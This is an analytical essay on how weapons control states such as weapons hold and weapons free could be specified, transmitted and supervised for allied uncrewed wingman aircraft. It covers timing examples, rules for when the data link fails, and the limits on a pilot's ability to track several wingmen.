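Australia already lets American pilots fly its F-35s under an agreement between the two air forces. A borrowed wingman's software, however, may contain its owner's limits on the use of force. Suppose Australia allows its MQ-28s to fire only at uncrewed aircraft and cruise missiles, and an American lead orders weapons free against all aircraft. Under the rule that the strictest order applies, the MQ-28 would not fire at an enemy fighter. The American pilot would need to know this before relying on the MQ-28 for protection, so it should report the conflict as soon as it receives the order.

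Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO’s Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, explains that some NATO rules of engagement already take a form that software could use, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and charts of safe distances. An ally could load such restrictions into a wingman before lending it, but restrictions that depend on judgment would be harder to load.

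The Joint Chiefs tell US commanders in an alliance or coalition force to follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. For procedures it has not ratified, they should still follow the multinational command's version if it applies and is consistent with US law and doctrine. A wingman programmed only with the American definitions might therefore need different settings in a NATO operation.

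Anderson considers a common communication architecture the highest priority for making NATO's uncrewed aircraft work together. Newdick (2026) reports in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* that the US Air Force's command in Europe is also trying to ensure that allied wingmen of different types can operate together. The allies need a common link, but they could still disagree about what a "weapons tight" message permits once it arrives.

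### What the order must contain

US forces generally pass control states by voice and tactical chat, which works because a person receives and interprets the order. A wingman has nobody aboard to do this, so the flight lead would have to hear the order and enter it by hand for each aircraft, possibly while evading a missile. Speech recognition could remove the typing, but it might confuse "weapons hold" with "hold fire". Chat messages avoid mishearing, but people write them in abbreviations that software could misread.

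A machine-readable order would put each part of the instruction in a separate field. The example is invented and covers strike aircraft returning to a base.

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Weapons hold | The wingman does not know what it may do |
| Area | A 40-kilometer corridor east of the base | The hold applies everywhere, or nowhere |
| Threat type | Aircraft, but not cruise missiles | The wingman lets a cruise missile reach the base |
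| Issuer | Sector air defense commander | The wingman cannot tell whether the sender may loosen a state |
| Start | 0400 | Some wingmen change before others |
| Expiry | 0420, then weapons tight | The hold continues after everyone has landed |
| Authentication | A code that proves who sent the order | An enemy can disarm the wingmen or loosen their state |
| Acknowledgment | Each wingman reports the state it has applied | The commander assumes a change that never happened |

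The order's area field must specify whether the area is fixed to the map or moves with something, such as a ship. The Joint Chiefs note that naval forces usually define their air defense zones by altitude, distance and direction from a ship, and these zones move with the ship. A wingman that lost contact with an aircraft carrier could no longer locate the carrier's zone exactly.

Authentication must also protect against old orders. An enemy could record a genuine "weapons hold" message and send it again the next day, and its code would still be valid. The start and expiry times would prevent this, provided the wingman's clock was accurate. A serial number would also help prevent a delayed message from replacing a newer one.

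A wingman should acknowledge an order by reporting which state is in effect, not only that the message arrived. It might receive the order but reject it because the sender lacked the authority, or apply it only to part of the area. But the reply is a radio transmission, and a wingman trying to stay hidden may have to remain silent. The commander would then have to treat the wingman as still in the old state and keep friendly aircraft away from it.

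People may understand the same order differently even when it is sent by data link. Because units implement data link messages differently, the Joint Chiefs advise planners to consider limiting the number of identity symbols. The same caution applies to control states, since three states with clear fields are probably safer than a dozen specialized ones that each supplier programs differently. People should also keep announcing changes by voice, because nearby pilots need to know what the wingmen may shoot at.

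### Thirty seconds

Few published figures exist for how long a change of state takes. The Joint Chiefs give none for missile batteries. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the YFQ-44A's software carried out an F-22 pilot's directives "in real time", which doesn't specify a duration. A worked example therefore has to rely on assumptions.

Suppose a wingman with a standing permission under weapons tight is flying toward an aircraft that a controller has declared hostile. The two are 60 kilometers apart and closing at 600 meters a second. The wingman will launch a missile when they are 40 kilometers apart, in about 33 seconds. The sector commander now learns that the target may be a damaged friendly jet and decides on weapons hold. All the delays in the table are assumptions.

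| Step | Relayed voice order | Data-link message | Preplanned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander speaks or enters the order | 10 s | 10 s | None |
| Order travels to the flight lead or wingman | 20 s, through two controllers | 2 s | None |
| Flight lead enters the order | 15 s | None | None |
| Wingman checks and applies the order | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **46 s** | **13 s** | **1 s** |
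| Distance covered meanwhile | 27.6 km | 7.8 km | 0.6 km |
| Result | 13 seconds too late | 20 seconds to spare | 32 seconds to spare |

The data link saves most of its time by removing the people who repeat and re-enter the order. If the flight lead had to approve the message and took 15 seconds, the total would rise to 28 seconds, and the change would arrive in time by only about five seconds. One lost message could use up that margin, since the sender would have to notice the missing acknowledgment and try again. This is a reason to send an order to tighten the status straight to the wingman, with a copy to the lead, and to require the lead's approval only for an order to loosen it.

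A preplanned change is fastest, but planners must foresee the need for it. If they had put wingmen under weapons hold in the return corridor from 0400 to 0420, a damaged jet in the corridor at 0410 would be safe from them without any new message, but a jet that had left the corridor to save fuel would not. Planners could widen the protected area, but this would also give an enemy more airspace in which to follow the returning aircraft.

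The example also assumes that the commander has already decided. When USS Gettysburg fired at American jets in 2024, almost five minutes passed between the radio request to stop shooting and any order to break off. A faster link would have done little to speed up that decision, and two aircraft closing at 600 meters a second would cover 180 kilometers in five minutes.

### Missiles already in flight

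In the voice example, the order to hold arrives 13 seconds after the wingman launches its missile. If the missile averages 1,000 meters a second and the target approaches at 300, they will meet about 31 seconds after launch. That leaves about 18 seconds after the order arrives, but weapons hold does not affect a missile already in flight.

To stop a missile the wingman has already fired, someone would have to send the equivalent of "hold fire". Fire control orders cover only surface-to-air units, so the Air Force would first need to define an equivalent for wingmen. The wingman would also need a way to divert or destroy the missile, and the public accounts of the wingman missile tests do not mention one.

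If the missile depended on the wingman for target updates, the wingman could stop sending them. This might not save the friendly jet, because the missile could continue toward the target's last known position and find the jet with its own seeker, as a Patriot interceptor may have done with the F/A-18 in 2003.

A hold order should not automatically make a wingman try to stop missiles already in flight, because some of them might be about to hit real attackers. The sender should choose whether to stop them, either in an extra field or in a separate order about one target. In the example, the best order might have been to cease engagement against the doubtful track, leaving the wingman free to deal with other aircraft. Such an order would be useful only before launch or while another missile was still waiting to be fired.

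### When the link fails

A wingman may lose its link because of jamming, distance, terrain or a broken radio. Schneider expects "vulnerabilities with data paths in whatever we do", and wants forces to be able to fight with information from their own sensors if distant sources fail. He was speaking generally, not about a wingman's permission to fire, but for the same reason, commanders may not want wingmen to become useless whenever they lose their link.

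There are three simple rules for the wingman's control state. The table is for a wingman with a standing permission under weapons tight and, for the last rule, an expiry 30 seconds after the last contact.

| Rule | After a 5-second dropout | After 10 minutes without contact | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last state | No change | The wingman may still fire | People cannot correct its mistakes |
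| Revert to weapons hold | The wingman loses its permission | The wingman may not fire | Brief jamming disarms it |
| Let the state expire | No change | The permission ended after 30 seconds | Jamming disarms it only if it lasts |

Keeping the last state matches air defense practice for missile batteries that lose all communications. But a wingman has nobody aboard who can look outside, question an odd track and decide to wait, as a battery's commander can. At 300 meters a second, it also covers 18 kilometers in a minute, so an order that suited its position when the link failed may not suit where it is ten minutes later.

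Directive 3000.09 does not forbid a "keep the last state" rule for an approved autonomous weapon that stays within its commander's limits, but the rule sets no time limit by itself. It would also be hard to reconcile with the directive's exemptions for supervised weapons.

If the wingman loses its connection to the pilot, reverting to weapons hold fits the directive more easily, because the wingman would choose no new targets. Both the directive and weapons hold could let it finish an attack the pilot had already ordered, but the pilot may have been trying to cancel that attack when the connection dropped. A short time limit on each attack order would reduce that danger.

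An immediate hold works poorly in conditions where radio links often drop briefly. If each of four wingmen lost contact for five seconds ten times an hour, and the flight lead needed 15 seconds to restore permission each time, the lead would spend ten minutes of every hour restoring permissions. The software could restore them automatically after checking that the order still stood, but an enemy could still stop the wingmen from firing for a few seconds when it chose, by jamming the links.

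A state that expires avoids both extremes. Each contact with the commander would restart a timer, and the permission would end when the timer ran out. The commander could set the timer to fit the situation. If friendly aircraft were due in the area in four minutes, the permission should end before then, but over empty ocean it might last longer. A thirty-second timer would limit the damage from an outdated order, though two aircraft closing at 600 meters a second would still get 18 kilometers closer in that time. The wingman would also be unsupervised until the timer ran out, so the timer alone would not bring it within the directive's exemptions.

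Only permissions should expire this way. A wingman that loses contact during a weapons hold should normally stay at hold, even if the original order would have returned it to weapons tight at 0420, because the commander may have since extended the hold, for example for a late aircraft. This rule is stricter than the Army's practice, in which a battery that loses contact still carries out scheduled changes. Commanders who need the wingman to resume fighting could make an exception for a narrow class of targets, such as cruise missiles heading for a base.

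Flying home can be dangerous for a wingman that has lost its permission. The U.S. Marine Corps notes that returning aircraft are hard to identify because they fly toward the areas that air defenders are protecting, and may have damage that keeps them from following their route or communicating. A wingman without a link could be just as hard to identify. Its route home should be in the air defense plan before takeoff, and nearby batteries should know when to expect it.

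### Supervision by exception

Anderson writes that most of the literature on these aircraft assumes a person will authorize any attack. Under supervision by exception, however, the wingman attacks unless a person stops it. The published accounts of the wingman tests contain no measurements of how well pilots supervise this way, such as how often they noticed a wrong target, how long they took to react or how many mistakes they missed.

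CSIS warns that wingmen could give pilots more information than the human mind can process, especially under physical stress and fear. This is plausible, but CSIS reached it by reasoning about fictional campaigns, not by running an experiment. It calls for tests of cockpit controls in demanding exercises such as Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat training exercise.

Control by exception can let a wingman attack before a busy pilot has checked its target. Suppose each wingman announces an attack and waits ten seconds for a veto, and the pilot needs eight seconds to check a target. If two wingmen announce attacks at the same time, the pilot finishes checking the first target after eight seconds and the second after 16, six seconds after the second wingman launched. If the wingmen had needed approval, the second attack would have waited until the pilot finished checking.

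A longer veto period would give the pilot more time, but at the speeds in the earlier example, the target would get six kilometers closer every ten seconds. That may be acceptable when the wingman is attacking a distant aircraft, but less so when a cruise missile is about to reach a base. Planners could therefore set a different veto period for each type of target.

The closest real evidence about operators losing track of a system's mode is John Hawley's disputed account of the "ready" order to Patriot launchers before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. Even if he is right, one accident cannot show how often operators make this error or whether a better display would have prevented it.

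An experiment could answer these questions before wingmen receive standing permissions. Pilots would fly simulated missions with one, two, four and eight wingmen, sometimes approving each attack and sometimes only vetoing it. Researchers would include some wrong targets and measure how many of the attacks on them the pilots stopped. They would also pause the simulation without warning and ask the pilots to report each wingman's current state. The study's main limit would be that pilots in a simulator expect mistakes and are not in danger, so they might perform better than they would in war.

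### Several wingmen in different states

European Security & Defence reports Lockheed Martin's claim of eight drones per pilot, and Airforce Technology describes a flight with a single wingman. Neither the claim nor the flight shows whether a pilot can remember different permissions for several aircraft.

A pilot may find it difficult to keep track of several wingmen when each can be in any of three states. If the pilot has a 95 percent chance of knowing each wingman's state, and errors about different wingmen are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 81 percent with four wingmen and 66 percent with eight. The real figures could be better or worse, depending largely on the display.

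Commanders can make the task easier by giving all the wingmen in an area the same state. A pilot would then have to remember only one state and perhaps one exception. A wingman's state would still change when it crossed a boundary, so the display should show the current state beside each aircraft and warn the pilot before a wingman enters an area with a looser state.

A command should name the new state, as in "weapons tight against cruise missiles until 0420", and each wingman should report it back. "Resume" would be ambiguous if two wingmen had been at weapons tight and two at weapons free before a hold, much as "ready" meant different things in Patriot's two modes. With these precautions, one pilot could plausibly supervise several wingmen that share a state. It is much less plausible that a pilot in combat could keep track of eight wingmen with separately assigned permissions.
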